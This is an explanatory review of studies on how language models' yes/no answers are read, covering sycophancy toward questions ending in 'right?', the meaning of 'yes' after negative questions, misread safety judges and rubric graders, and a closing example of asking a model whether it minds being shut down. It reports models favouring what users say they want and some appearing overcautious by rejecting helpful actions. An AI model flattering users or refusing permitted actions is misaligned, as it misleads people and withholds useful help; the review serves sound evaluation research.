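The preferences discussed so far don't depend on what the user wants to hear. But a question such as "Coffee is the better choice, right?" reveals which answer the user hopes for. Researchers call a model's tendency to give that answer sycophancy, and one might expect the tag (the added "right?") to increase it.

Parikh (2026) tested this in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* with 20 everyday choices, such as coffee or tea and buying or renting a home. The study covered 45 models in July 2026 and 106 by October. Parikh asked about both options in each choice, using a neutral question, one ending in "right?" and one ending in "maybe?". Every prompt told the model to reply only "Yes" or "No". A constant preference for "yes" affects all three questions equally, so differences between the answers show the effect of adding "right?" or "maybe?".

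Parikh also varied the question itself. The table gives the average share of "yes" answers.

| Neutral question | Neutral | "right?" | "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is coffee the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, after naming both coffee and tea | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with coffee?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

On average, "right?" reduced agreement under all three wordings, though only slightly when the question named both options. "Maybe?" produced more agreement than "right?" in nearly every model. This may be partly because "Coffee is the better choice, maybe?" can mean that coffee *might* be better, and a model can agree with that for both coffee and tea. This explanation works less well for "I should go with coffee, maybe?", where agreement was still 21 points higher than with "right?".

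With the first wording, older models tended to agree slightly more when the question ended in "right?", and newer ones agreed less. Adding "right?" changed agreement by +4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo but −28 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and by +7 for Claude 3 Haiku but −39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Of the six model families, only DeepSeek did not change direction in this way. The trend was much weaker when the question named both options, and there was no reliable trend with "Should I go with coffee?", where older models already agreed less when "right?" was added.

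Parikh repeated the first test with A and B instead of "yes" and "no", and much of the agreement that "right?" had produced disappeared. The effect fell from +24 to +6 points for the model Phi-4, and from +16 to zero for the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. In these models, "right?" had apparently increased the preference for the word "yes" more than the tendency to agree with the user. Newer models still agreed less when "right?" was added. Of the 49 models that had clearly done so in the first test, 48 did so again with letters.

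Parikh argues that Braun's study can't separate agreement from a preference for a word, because its items have correct answers and its design runs in only one direction. Braun's "disagree" questions partly address this criticism, since they reverse what "yes" means. But Braun never reversed the category named in the question, whereas Parikh asks about both coffee and tea.

Newer models resist "right?" but still tend to favor what users say they want. When the user said "I've settled on coffee. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by an average of 24 points over the neutral question, and rose in 105 of the 106 models. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less after "right?" but 48 points more after this statement. Both versions reveal the user's preference, so Luna apparently responds to the form of the request. Parikh suggests that developers may have trained models to resist questions like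 the one with "right?", but the experiment can't establish this.

A lower share of "yes" also doesn't measure how often the models disagreed. "No" could mean that tea is better, that neither drink is better, or that the model declines to choose. A human coder examined 47 longer replies beginning with "no" and classified 24 as refusals or versions of "it depends". So "right?" may make some models less willing to judge at all.

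Parikh also tested four series of openly available models at different stages of training. None of the original models agreed noticeably more with "maybe?" than with "right?", but all four final versions did, by 10 to 28 points. Later training seems to cause this difference, as well as the bias towards "no" that Cheung and colleagues found. Later training didn't produce the resistance to "right?" in any of the four series, so that resistance probably comes from something else in how companies train their newer commercial models.

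## What does a model's "yes" affirm after a negative question?

Even if a model has no bias toward "yes" or "no", its "yes" may affirm a different proposition than readers assume, as Carla's did on the clinic's form. To find out how often this happens, Huang and colleagues had eight language models judge moral stories and compared the first word of each reply with the sentence that followed it.

The researchers used 105 short stories in which someone does something that may or may not be wrong. They took 85 from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, a published collection with ratings of how wrong people find each act, and wrote the other 20 themselves. Before running any model, they classed 26 stories as acceptable, 46 as contested and 33 as violations. They used all the stories in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, but only 45 in Korean and French. Translation services and language models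 translated the stories, but the researchers wrote the questions separately for each language. A literal translation of "Do you not agree?" may sound odd or mean something slightly different.

The eight models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Mistral Medium 3.5 and the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8. Five answered without reasoning first, and Sol reasoned at its low setting, so the results mostly describe quick answers.

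The models gave 1.1 million replies to several forms of question, in several formats. The central comparison uses about 156,000 of them. Half of these answered a plain question, such as "Do you agree with what Elsa did?", and half a negative one, such as "Do you not agree with what Elsa did?" Each kind of question also had a version with "disagree" in place of "agree". The prompt told the model to start with yes or no, and the model then stated its view in a sentence.

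### Two readings of one reply

Suppose Elsa has read her sister's diary, and the question is "Do you not agree with what Elsa did?" The table shows one reply for each combination of "yes" or "no" with a sentence that agrees or disagrees with what she did. These replies are invented, but Huang and colleagues found all four combinations in the models' answers to this question.

| Invented reply | View of what Elsa did | Mapping |
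|---|---|---|
| "Yes, I agree with what she did." | agrees | polarity |
| "No, I do not agree with what she did." | does not agree | polarity |
| "Yes, I do not agree with what she did." | does not agree | agreement |
| "No, I agree with what she did." | agrees | agreement |

For the first reading, a simple program looked only at the reply's opening word and gave it a meaning that the researchers had fixed in advance. For the second, the judge, Claude Sonnet 5, saw the story, the question and the whole reply, and had to ignore the opening word and report what the rest asserted. It could also report that a reply took both sides or no position, and the researchers left such replies out of the comparison.

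Both readings use the same reply, so a difference between them can't come from a model's answer changing between two questions. It could still come from one of the other two causes of a misread answer.

As with Anna and Carla, a missed negation and the polarity mapping both produce "Yes, I agree", so we can't tell them apart even from the full sentence. But a missed negation is unlikely to cause "Yes, I do not agree".

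A model that tends to start its answers with one word, such as "no", might do so before giving its real view, as in "No, I agree with what she did." After a negative question, this would look like the agreement mapping. But a model with this habit should also answer plain questions this way, where neither mapping would explain it, so the plain questions serve as a control.

### How often the word and the sentence disagree

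After plain questions, the two readings disagreed on 3.3% of replies. After negative questions, they disagreed on 31.3%.

A preference for "no" doesn't explain the increase. Huang and colleagues measured this preference by comparing answers to opposite keyings, and it was weaker on average after negative questions (−0.04) than after plain ones (−0.11). Random variation doesn't explain the increase either. When they repeated a prompt three times and let the model answer in a free sentence, the three judgments conflicted for 2.5% of plain questions and 4.0% of negative ones.

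How much damage the mismatch does depends on how many replies the reader gets backwards. Suppose that a model condemns an act in a share c of its replies, and that the reader reverses a share a of all replies, whatever the story. The reader will count a condemnation whenever he reads a condemning reply correctly or an approving one incorrectly, so:

measured share = (1 − a)c + a(1 − c) = a + (1 − 2a)c

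The next table applies this to three stories. The model always condemns the act in the first story, condemns the act in the second story half the time, and never condemns the act in the third.

| Replies read backwards | First story | Second story | Third story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 30% | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 30% | 50% | 70% |

If the reader gets 30% of replies backwards, the stories stay in the right order, but the differences between them shrink by more than half, so chance variation can more easily change the order. At 50%, the results contain no information about the model's judgment, and above 50% the order is reversed. Asking every question with both "agree" and "disagree" doesn't prevent this, because the same wrong rule reverses the answers to both.

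In the actual study, the result varied greatly. For each of the 48 combinations of a model and a language, Huang and colleagues calculated the correlation between the scores the stories got from the opening word and the scores they got from the sentence. A correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. After negative questions, the median correlation was 0.67. In about a tenth of the combinations it was −0.10 or lower, so the opening words were no use for telling which acts the model condemned. In another tenth it was at least 0.94, and someone who checked only those combinations would have seen no problem.

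The sentences were much more stable. Their scores correlated at 0.94 with those from separate replies to negative questions, where the model did not have to start with "yes" or "no", so that requirement did not change the models' stated views much. The negative wording didn't either, since free sentences after negative questions also correlated at 0.94 with free sentences after plain ones. After a plain question, the word alone correlated at 0.92 with free sentences. The problem comes from reading the word alone after a negative question.

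When the models could answer in their own words, negative questions barely changed how they ranked the stories. Huang and colleagues compared the models' scores with published human ratings of wrongness, and for free sentences the average correlation was 0.63 after both plain and negative questions. For the opening word, it was 0.60 after plain questions and only 0.25 after negative ones. An evaluator who saw only the opening words could easily mistake this drop for a change in the models' morals. The researchers used the same English ratings for all six languages, so these figures don't measure how well a model reflects the morals of Japan or France.

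### "Don't you think?" and "Do you not agree?"

Huang and colleagues found the mapping behind each reply by taking the judged sentence as given and checking which mapping would make the opening word fit it. They call the share of replies that fit the polarity mapping the polarity share. A share of 1 means "yes" always went with the positive sentence, and a share of 0 means it always confirmed the negative one.

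In English, the meaning of "yes" depended on how the question was worded. It nearly always meant that Elsa was wrong after questions such as "Don't you think Elsa was wrong?", where the average polarity share was 0.99, and "Wasn't Elsa wrong?", where it was 0.97. The average was 0.22 for "Do you not agree with what Elsa did?" and similar questions with "disagree", "support" and "oppose", and a "yes" to "Do you not agree?" usually meant "I do not agree".

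This fits Goodhue's rule that, in American English, a "yes" after a fronted "n't" can only be positive. But the questions also differ in other ways. The first two ask whether an act was right or wrong, while the third asks about the model's own attitude, and half of its versions contain a second, implicit negative, as in "Do you not oppose what Elsa did?" So the position of "not" may not explain the whole difference.

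The polarity share of 0.22 is also evidence that the models take the "not" into account. If they had ignored it, they would have answered "Do you not agree?" the same way as "Do you agree?", and the share would have been close to 1. A high share for "Don't you think Elsa was wrong?" is less informative, because a model that ignored the "n't" would also produce a high share. But if Goodhue is right that this "n't" is not part of the proposition, ignoring it would not change which proposition the model is answering.

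This result may surprise English speakers. Goodhue and Wagner's participants preferred "No, I'm not coming" to "Yes, I'm not coming", while the models more often used "yes" to confirm the negative. The two studies are hard to compare directly, since one asked people to rate replies about an office meeting and the other collected moral judgments from models. But evaluators shouldn't assume that a model uses "yes" the way they do.

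### The same question in six languages

The table gives the average polarity share for the three kinds of question in each language. The last column shows how widely the models varied on the third kind.

| Language | Like "Don't you think it was wrong?" | Like "Wasn't it wrong?" | Like "Do you not agree?" | Lowest and highest model, "Do you not agree?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.01 to 0.50 |
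| French | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.57 to 0.99 |
| German | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.24 to 0.87 |
| Chinese | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.29 to 0.70 |
| Japanese | 0.80 | no equivalent | 0.42 | 0.24 to 0.58 |
| Korean | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.64 |

The models use the polarity mapping for the first kind of question in every language, including Japanese and Korean, which linguists usually class as agreement-based. Human speakers may do the same. Descriptions of Japanese distinguish neutral negative questions from those that expect a positive answer, and "Don't you think it was wrong?" sounds like it expects one.

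For the second kind, a "yes" to "Wasn't it right?" in English nearly always meant that the act was right, but a "yes" to the corresponding Chinese question usually meant that it was not. The models' moral judgments varied much less between languages. Across plain questions answered in free sentences, a model's scores in two languages correlated at 0.90 on average. A researcher who compared the "yes" totals might therefore mistake a difference in what "yes" means for a difference in morals.

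In English, models used the polarity mapping far more after questions like "Wasn't it wrong?" than after questions like "Do you not agree?", but in Chinese the order was reversed. The Chinese questions of the third kind include a rhetorical adverb, *nandao*, which the English ones lack and which may have raised the figure.

French *si* and German *doch* contradict a negative, and the prompts in those languages listed them among the words a model could begin with. The average for German "Do you not agree?" was still 0.59, with some models well above an even split and others well below it. Berlin students also differed in whether they confirmed a negative with *ja* or *nein*, although they were responding to statements rather than questions.

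Averages near 0.5 are hard to interpret. A model might be alternating between the mappings, but it could get the same average by beginning every reply with "no". It would then appear to use the polarity mapping in "No, I do not agree" and the agreement mapping in "No, I agree". Huang and colleagues therefore also report the shares separately for replies that confirm the negative and replies that reject it. A constant first word is unlikely to be the main explanation for the English 0.22. The questions came in both keyings, so the two kinds of reply should have been about equally common, and a constant first word would have given a share close to 0.5.

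No simple rule would have decoded all of these answers. We can estimate from the study's figures how often different rules would have failed on the questions in the table, weighting each question type by its number of replies. A reader who assumed the polarity mapping throughout would have misread about 34% of the answers, close to the 31.3% in the study's own comparison. A reader who knew the more common mapping for each language and kind of question would still have misread about 26%. This knowledge would have helped most in English, where errors would have fallen from about 26% to 8%. It wouldn't have helped in German, because the polarity mapping was the more common one for each kind of question.

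### Two models, one *hai*

What a "yes" affirms sometimes depends on the model, even when the question is the same. The Japanese question *Hantai shinai n desu ka?* means "Do you not oppose it?" Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and Qwen mostly used the polarity mapping to answer it, while Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Mistral mostly used the agreement mapping. Huang and colleagues put Gemini and Sol in neither group.

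Suppose that Opus and Haiku both answer *hai* ("yes") about the diary. Opus probably means that it opposes what Elsa did, and Haiku probably means that it doesn't. An evaluator who compared only their first words would report that they agreed. If one said *hai* and the other *iie* ("no"), he would report a disagreement that probably didn't exist. Anthropic makes both models, so learning one rule for each developer wouldn't solve the problem.

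Even within one model, the mapping from "yes" to a meaning is a tendency, not a fixed rule. In English, the highest polarity share any model had for "Do you not agree?" was 0.50. Unless that model was always answering with the same word, a reader who knew its share could still only guess what its next "yes" would mean.

### Can we trust the judge?

These results depend on the judge reading the sentences correctly. The judge was one of the eight language models under study. If it had trouble with negation, it might have misread replies such as "Yes, I do not oppose what she did" and created the mismatch itself.

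To check, Huang and colleagues took a sample in which the word and the sentence conflicted. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 reread it, as did the original judge, Claude Sonnet 5, this time with much more reasoning.

| Judge | Upheld the sentence, negative questions | Upheld the sentence, plain questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 93.5% | 48.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92.8% | 49.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high reasoning | 96.4% | 48.1% |

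The stronger judges nearly always confirmed the original reading of the sentence after negative questions. All three confirmed it for 809 of the 880 replies they all labeled, and none did for 23. After plain questions, which produced few conflicts, they confirmed it only about half the time, so many of those conflicts were probably the original judge's mistakes. If the sample is representative, correcting for such mistakes would lower the mismatch rate from 3.3% to about 1.6% after plain questions and from 31.3% to about 29% after negative ones, which would widen the relative gap between them.

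All three of these judges are Claude models, so they could make the same mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the same label as the original judge for 95.5% of a broader sample of 4,590 replies. Only 152 of those replies answered a negative question and had to begin with yes or no, and Astra agreed with the original judge on 93.4% of them.

Native readers of English, Chinese, German and Japanese also checked the judge by labeling 100 replies each, drawn from the same broad sample, without seeing its answers. They agreed with the judge on 95.5% of the replies. All 18 disagreements were about replies that the judge considered mixed, typically because the model took a side and then added a reservation, so a reader and the judge never chose opposite sides. This is good evidence that the judge could tell approval from condemnation. It is weaker evidence about the replies that matter most here,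 because the readers saw at most 152 of those and probably far fewer.

The Korean and French results need more caution because no native reader reviewed the questions or translated stories in those languages, and nobody checked the judge's labels for them. Unnatural questions might have led the models to use an unusual mapping. The main conclusion doesn't depend on these two languages, because English, Chinese, German and Japanese show the same variation.

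### Are models different from people?

The study can't answer this, because no people answered questions about the same stories. The published ratings measure how wrong people find the acts, not what they mean by "yes" to a negative question about them.

Huang and colleagues collected answers to negative questions from recorded conversations, film subtitles, parliamentary debates and other dialogue, and compared them with the models' answers. They treat this material only as background. The samples are small, and a judge model had to decide what each speaker meant. A remark in a meeting or a line from a film is also very different from a one-sentence verdict on a moral story. A better comparison would give people the same stories and questions as the models, ask them to begin with yes or no, and interpret their sentences in the same way.

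### Related evidence from other studies

*Same Judgment, Different Yes* appeared in late October 2026, and no other team seems to have repeated it yet. Huang's earlier study of 20 moral dilemmas supports part of the paper's method, because it suggests that a judge model can recover a moral decision from ordinary sentences. In one test, models stated their decisions in free text, and judge models from two families recorded which course of action each reply chose. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the replies and never assigned a reply to opposite courses. The decisions also correlated well with the models' numerical ratings of the two courses, with a median correlation of 0.87. But Huang is also the first author of the later study, and the earlier one did not test which proposition a "yes" affirms after a negative question.

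The nearest independent evidence comes from Hasan and colleagues, who asked models logic questions with known answers. They also found that the mapping seems to depend on the exact wording. Averaged over 29 models, accuracy was 58.4% for "Is it false that...?" and 56.5% for "Is it not probable that...?", but only 29.2% for "Does it not follow that...?" Their scoring assumes the agreement mapping, so we would expect accuracy far below 50% if many models used the polarity mapping. Some of the strongest models had the largest drops. Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each scored at least 60 points lower on "Does it not follow" than on the other negated questions.

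The models' answers to "Does it not follow...?" complicate the explanation based on the position of "not". The "not" comes after the subject in that question, as it does in "Do you not agree?", yet the models seem to have favored the polarity mapping for the first and the agreement mapping for the second. This may be because people often use "Does it not follow...?" rhetorically, to press a conclusion on someone, so a model may treat it like "Doesn't it follow...?" Hasan and colleagues thought "Is it not probable...?" could also sound like a request for agreement, but the models did nearly as well on it as on "Is it false that...?"

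The models may also have overlooked the "not" in "Does it not follow" more often than in the other questions. The benchmark can't rule this out because it records only the first word of each answer. Asking the same questions again and reading each answer in full would help, at least with replies such as "Yes, it does not follow".

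## What goes wrong when safety judgements are read from yes or no?

Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot gives dangerous advice. It can't have people read a million conversations, so it asks another language model for a verdict on each and reports the share judged dangerous. Content classifiers give similar verdicts on whether to block a message, as do models that grade other models' answers. Researchers also ask models directly whether an action is acceptable. In each case, a program can turn the verdict into a number without anyone reading a full sentence.

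Many of these questions contain no negative. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tests judge models with "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) asks models about a planned action with "Is using the tool a wise choice in this situation?" A "yes" to either question means the same under both mappings.

Other systems do use negatives. The grading instructions in *RubricHub* (2026), a collection of marking schemes, include the criterion "fails to give the user accurate information", where "fails" is an implicit negative. Two audits of models' ethical views use explicit negatives, in proposals such as "They should not rob the store to pay for the surgery." A developer could also add a negative to a classifier's question without expecting trouble, but the typed decision models sold for this kind of work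 mostly ignored the words "Is it false that".

### "Is it harmful?" and "Is it safe?"

A judge that finds a chatbot's reply harmless should answer "no" to "Is this harmful?" and "yes" to "Is this safe?" If the judge is biased toward "no", the first question will make the chatbot look safer than it is, and the second will make it look more dangerous. The two mappings don't cause this, because "harmful" is only an implicit negative.

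Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, measured how much the wording of a safety judge's prompt affects its verdicts, though without reversing the question. Six models replied to the 400 requests in HarmBench, a standard set of requests for harmful or forbidden content. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the replies under twelve prompts, which all defined harm the same way and asked for the verdict "harmful" or "not_harmful". Depending on the prompt, it judged between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's replies harmful. Even prompts that differed only in surface wording gave results up to 20.1 points apart. Verdicts on copyright requests varied most, by 39.6 points, while those on harassment did not vary.

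Zhang had no human verdicts for comparison, so nobody knows which prompt was most accurate. But the results show that it would be hard to compare "safe" with "harmful" using only one question of each kind. A ten-point gap might come from the change of term or from some incidental phrase, so a researcher would need several wordings of each question.

Dong and colleagues ran a closer test, although they asked whether an action was warranted, not whether it was harmful. Their questions describe a physical problem and a tool, such as a very dry room and a humidifier. A formula scores how much closer the tool would bring the room to normal:

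score = |v| − |v + m|

Here v is the room's distance from normal, and m is the change the tool makes. A very dry room has v = −2. A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture scores 2 − 0 = 2, so using it is wise. An industrial dehumidifier that removes three steps scores 2 − 5 = −3, so using it is not wise. Scores range from −3 to 3, and the right answer is "yes" whenever the score is above zero.

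For each model, Dong and colleagues fitted a curve to the answers and found the threshold, the score at which "yes" and "no" were equally likely. A model with a threshold above zero looks cautious because it turns down some helpful actions. Of the 21 models with a well-determined threshold, 18 looked cautious.

The researchers then asked 16 of the models reversed questions such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", to which "no" means that the person should use it. If t is the model's real threshold and b its preference for the word "no", the two kinds of question give:

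plain threshold = t + b

reversed threshold = t − b

This is balanced keying again, so half the sum gives the threshold and half the difference gives the preference. For four models (three versions of Qwen3.5 and GLM-4-32B), b was between 3 and 4 and t was within one point of zero. If b is 3.5 and t is 0, then according to the fitted curves the model will usually say "no" when asked whether even the most helpful action is wise, and also when asked whether even the most damaging one is a mistake. An evaluator would call the model timid if they used only the first question and reckless if they used only the second.

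The other twelve models still looked cautious after this correction. Some double "no" answers could also be sincere, since an action can be neither wise nor a mistake. But that doesn't explain why a model would answer "no" when asked whether using a humidifier in a very dry room is wise.

### Criteria that describe a fault

Researchers often grade long answers with a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model checks one at a time. Some criteria describe faults and carry negative points. The judge marks a criterion "true" if the answer meets it, so "true" on one of these criteria means the answer has the fault and loses points.

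The instructions in *RubricHub* illustrate this with a user who asks whether smoking is good for you and an assistant who replies that it is bad. The criterion "fails to give the user accurate information" is not met, so the judge should return "false". A judge that returned "true" because the answer was good would make the assistant lose points for a correct answer. Like Carla, the judge would have understood the answer, but the program would take "true" to mean that the assistant had failed to give accurate information.

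To prevent this, the instructions tell the judge to report "whether the criteria is met, and not whether the response is good or not". *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) includes the same warning in its judge prompt for HealthBench, a medical benchmark. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, repeats the point over several paragraphs and also tells the judge whether each criterion is negative. Developers evidently expect judges to make this mistake, but the warnings don't show how often it happens or whether they help prevent it.

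*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) instead has the judge answer PRESENT if a fault occurs and NOT_PRESENT if it doesn't, and the program converts these to 0 and 1. A judge is less likely to use "present" than "yes" as praise. However, the judge must also answer PRESENT when the fault is that the response leaves out something it should have included.

A criterion can also contain an explicit negative, such as "The reply does not recommend antibiotics." If the judge has to say whether a reply meets this criterion, its "no" might mean "No, it doesn't meet it", which fails the reply, or "No, it doesn't recommend them", which passes it.

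Overall accuracy could easily stay high despite such errors. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that 90.2% of the criteria in *RubricHub* require something to be present and only 8.6% require something to be absent. A judge that reversed its verdict on every criterion of the second kind, and made no other mistakes, would still be right more than 90% of the time.

The consequences are worse if developers use the verdicts to train a model, because the model would earn points for what the criterion forbids. Ryu and colleagues found that training on ordinary rubric scores made models worse at satisfying criteria that require something to be absent. A model that mostly earns points for adding content will tend to add too much, so this finding is not evidence of misreading.

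Reversed questions can also make a good judge look unreliable. An earlier version of *JudgeSense* asked judges whether a response was accurate and also whether it contained factual errors. A judge that correctly answered "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second appeared to contradict itself, because the scoring did not reverse either answer. The apparent rate of contradictions was nearly the same for every judge, so Bellibatlu and colleagues concluded that their benchmark was at fault. They withdrew the figure and removed the reversed questions, so their current results, for 25 judges, do not measure how well judges handle such questions. Even without reversals, rewording the question about factual accuracy lowered a judge's agreement with itself by about 6 points more than asking the same question twice did.

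### "They should" and "They should not"

In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked 23 models about 14 ethical dilemmas, two each from medicine, finance, business, education, science, war and law. In one, a repairman can't afford an operation that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he knows of a store that would be easy to rob. The prompt gives the model either "They should rob the store to pay for the surgery" or the same proposal with "should not", and the model answers "agree" or "disagree". Each model answered each version 30 times.

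To compare the two versions, Elkins and Chun converted the answers into a single measure of endorsement.

| Proposal | "Agree" counts as | "Disagree" counts as |
|---|---|---|
| "They should rob the store" | endorsing the robbery | not endorsing it |
| "They should not rob the store" | not endorsing it | endorsing the robbery |

*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) reports a similar audit of 16 models, using the same scoring rule. The next table shows the average endorsement in both audits.

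| Audit and proposal | Small open models | US commercial models | Chinese commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 models, "should" | 29% | 25% | 31% |
| 23 models, "should not" | 80% | 40% | 27% |
| 16 models, "should" | 24% | 25% | 37% |
| 16 models, "should not" | 77% | 34% | 21% |

The small open models seem to favor an action far more when the proposal forbids it. Large commercial models can show the same pattern in some dilemmas. In the 16-model audit, the US models' apparent endorsement of the robbery rose from 40% to 98%. With reasoning switched on, Grok 4.1 was less sensitive to the framing, and the largest gap between its average results fell from 47 to 20 points. Neither audit includes the strongest models of October 2026.

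Both audits also used longer proposals, such as "They should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store." With these proposals, the open models' apparent endorsement of robbery and the other actions reached 97% in one audit and 100% in the other. These results are hard to interpret because someone could reject that proposal out of concern for the daughter without approving of the robbery.

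The two audits probably share data. They use the same dilemmas and the same number of samples, and 15 of the 16 models in the smaller audit are also on the larger one's lists. Both report that the framing had a significant effect in 61.9% of model-dilemma pairs. That can't be exactly right for the smaller audit, which ran 224 tests, since 138 would be 61.6% and 139 would be 62.1%. The smaller audit also cites an "earlier" analysis of randomness whose result, an increase of 0.13, matches one in the larger audit. Elkins and Chun don't state that they reused the replies, but it would be unwise to count the second result as a replication of the first.

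### What did "disagree" mean?

The scoring hides a simple pattern in the open models' answers. In the larger audit, they disagreed with "They should" 71% of the time and with "They should not" 80% of the time. In the smaller one, the figures were 76% and 77%. So these models mostly said "disagree" to both, which has at least four possible explanations:

- They overlooked the "not", as Anna did.
- They favored the word "disagree", as Ben might have.
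- They used "disagree" to mean "No, they shouldn't", and so agreed with the negative proposal.
- They thought the action permissible but not required, in which case they could consistently reject both proposals.

Only the last is a coherent view of the action that differs from opposing it, and even that isn't an endorsement. Elkins and Chun therefore call their measure in the smaller audit an upper bound on genuine endorsement. They also had two people read 198 of the replies, including the short explanation after each verdict, and classify the model's view. The scoring rule had counted 102 of these as endorsements.

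| The model's view, according to the readers | Replies counted as endorsements |
|---|---|
| Supports the action | 63 |
| Opposes it | 25 |
| Uncertain, or "it depends" | 8 |
| Refuses to answer | 5 |
| Permissible but not required | 1 |

Of the 102 "endorsements", 39 were not genuine, and most of those 39 came from replies that opposed the action. The last row has only one reply, which suggests that "permissible" was not a common reason for disagreeing. But this reason may be undercounted, because the models had to choose "agree" or "disagree" before justifying the choice.

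The 25 opposing replies are what we would expect if a model answered "disagree" to "They should not rob the store" and then explained that robbery is wrong. The model may have used "disagree" to agree with a negative, as the man in the Dutch survey handbook's asylum example used "no". It may also have missed the "not", or have a habit of starting with "disagree". The explanation shows the model's view of robbery, but not which of these mistakes or conventions produced the verdict.

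These conflicts were most common in the small open models, which also had the most extreme results. The verdict contradicted the explanation in 21 of their 66 replies (32%), compared with 4.5% of replies from US commercial models and 3% from Chinese ones. For negated proposals of both lengths, the readers found genuine support in 32% to 36% of replies from each of the three groups. The large difference between open and commercial models therefore seems to come mainly from the scoring rule.

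Under the scoring rule, average endorsement across all 16 models rises from about 28% for "should" to about 42% for "should not", while the readers' estimates, weighted to represent the full set of replies, fall from 34% to 26%. The sample is too small to establish a real fall, particularly since only 48 of the 198 replies answered proposals without "not", but it gives no sign that "should not" made the models more favorable to the action. The readers' 34% is also higher than the "upper bound" of 28% for the same proposals, so the bound is only approximate.

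Readers can easily lose track of what an answer means after two reversals. In a dilemma about a soldier ordered to fire on a building, the small open models scored 100% with both "should" and "should not". Under Elkins and Chun's scoring rule, this means the models agreed that the soldier should fire and disagreed that he should not, which is consistent. Elkins and Chun conclude that the models ignored the "not", but models that ignored it would have agreed with both proposals and scored 0% on the second.

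### How 10% becomes 72%

Rare judgements are especially vulnerable to reversed answers. Suppose a model reviews 1,000 requests and objects to 100 of them. The developer asks "Do you not object to this request?" and counts each "yes" as an objection.

Let p be the polarity share. When the model objects, it says "yes" with probability p. When it doesn't object, it says "yes" with probability 1 − p, meaning "Yes, I do not object." So:

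measured rate = 0.1p + 0.9(1 − p)

We can use Huang and colleagues' English averages for p, which are 0.97 for questions like "Wasn't it wrong?" and 0.22 for questions like "Do you not agree?" The table applies these values to two invented questions.

| Question | p | Real objections counted | Other replies counted | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Isn't this request wrong?" | 0.97 | 97 | 27 | 12.4% |
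| "Do you not object to this request?" | 0.22 | 22 | 702 | 72.4% |

The true rate is 10% in both rows. With the second question, the developer would think the model objected to most requests, but 97% of the objections she counted would be false, and she would miss 78 of the 100 real ones.

If she reversed the rule for the second question and counted "no" as an objection, she would get 27.6%, still nearly three times the true rate. The reversed rule would read most replies correctly, but so many replies contain no objection that the 22% of them it misreads would outnumber all the real objections.

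This is an illustration, not an estimate for any actual safety test, and it assumes that p is the same whether or not the model objects. If p were 0.22 for replies that object and 0.97 for the rest, the measured rate would be 0.022 + 0.027 = 4.9%, and the model would seem to object less often than it does. If the two values were swapped, the measured rate would be 79.9%.

A developer who knew p could work backwards to the true rate:

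true rate = (measured rate − (1 − p))/(2p − 1)

For the second question, this gives (0.724 − 0.78)/(−0.56) = 10%, as it should. But if she thought p was 0.25 instead of 0.22, she would get 5.2%, and if she thought it was 0.20, she would get 12.7%.

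## What can a model's yes or no say about the model itself?

Suppose an interviewer asks a language model "Do you mind being shut down?" and allows only "yes" or "no". Taken literally, "yes" means the model objects. But people also use "mind" to ask permission, and some models tend to give the same answer whatever the question, so either answer could mean several things.

| What the model may be doing | "Yes" | "No" |
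|---|---|---|
| Answering the literal question | "I object" | "I don't object" |
| Answering a request for permission | "You may shut me down" | "Please don't" |
| Denying that it can mind anything | not a likely answer | "I have no feelings about it" |
| Favoring a word | says nothing about shutdown | says nothing about shutdown |

The interviewer can remove most of this uncertainty by asking for a full sentence. If the model replies "Yes, I would object to being shut down", she knows which proposition it has affirmed, but not whether the proposition is true. A one-line computer program can print the same sentence, and nobody would conclude from this that the program would object to being shut down.

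With moral judgements, the main difficulty is finding out what view the model expresses. A model's statement about itself also has to be accurate, and even a clear statement can be false.

### Introverted and extraverted

Researchers have often given models personality questionnaires designed for people. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) reported that models of the time often affirmed both "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted". Neither statement contains "not", so the polarity and agreement mappings can't explain this. A person in the middle might accept both with reservations, but frequent agreement with opposites suggests a habit of agreeing. The models' answers also didn't group into the five personality traits usually found in human answers, so even a consistent score might not mean the same thing as it does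 in people.

Opposite statements can expose a habit of agreeing, but not a habit of giving flattering answers. A model with the second habit would accept "I am considerate" and reject "I am selfish" however it behaved, and its answers would be consistent. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) addresses this with a graded forced choice between statements matched for desirability, so that a habit of giving flattering answers doesn't favor either one. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) makes the broader claim stated in its title.

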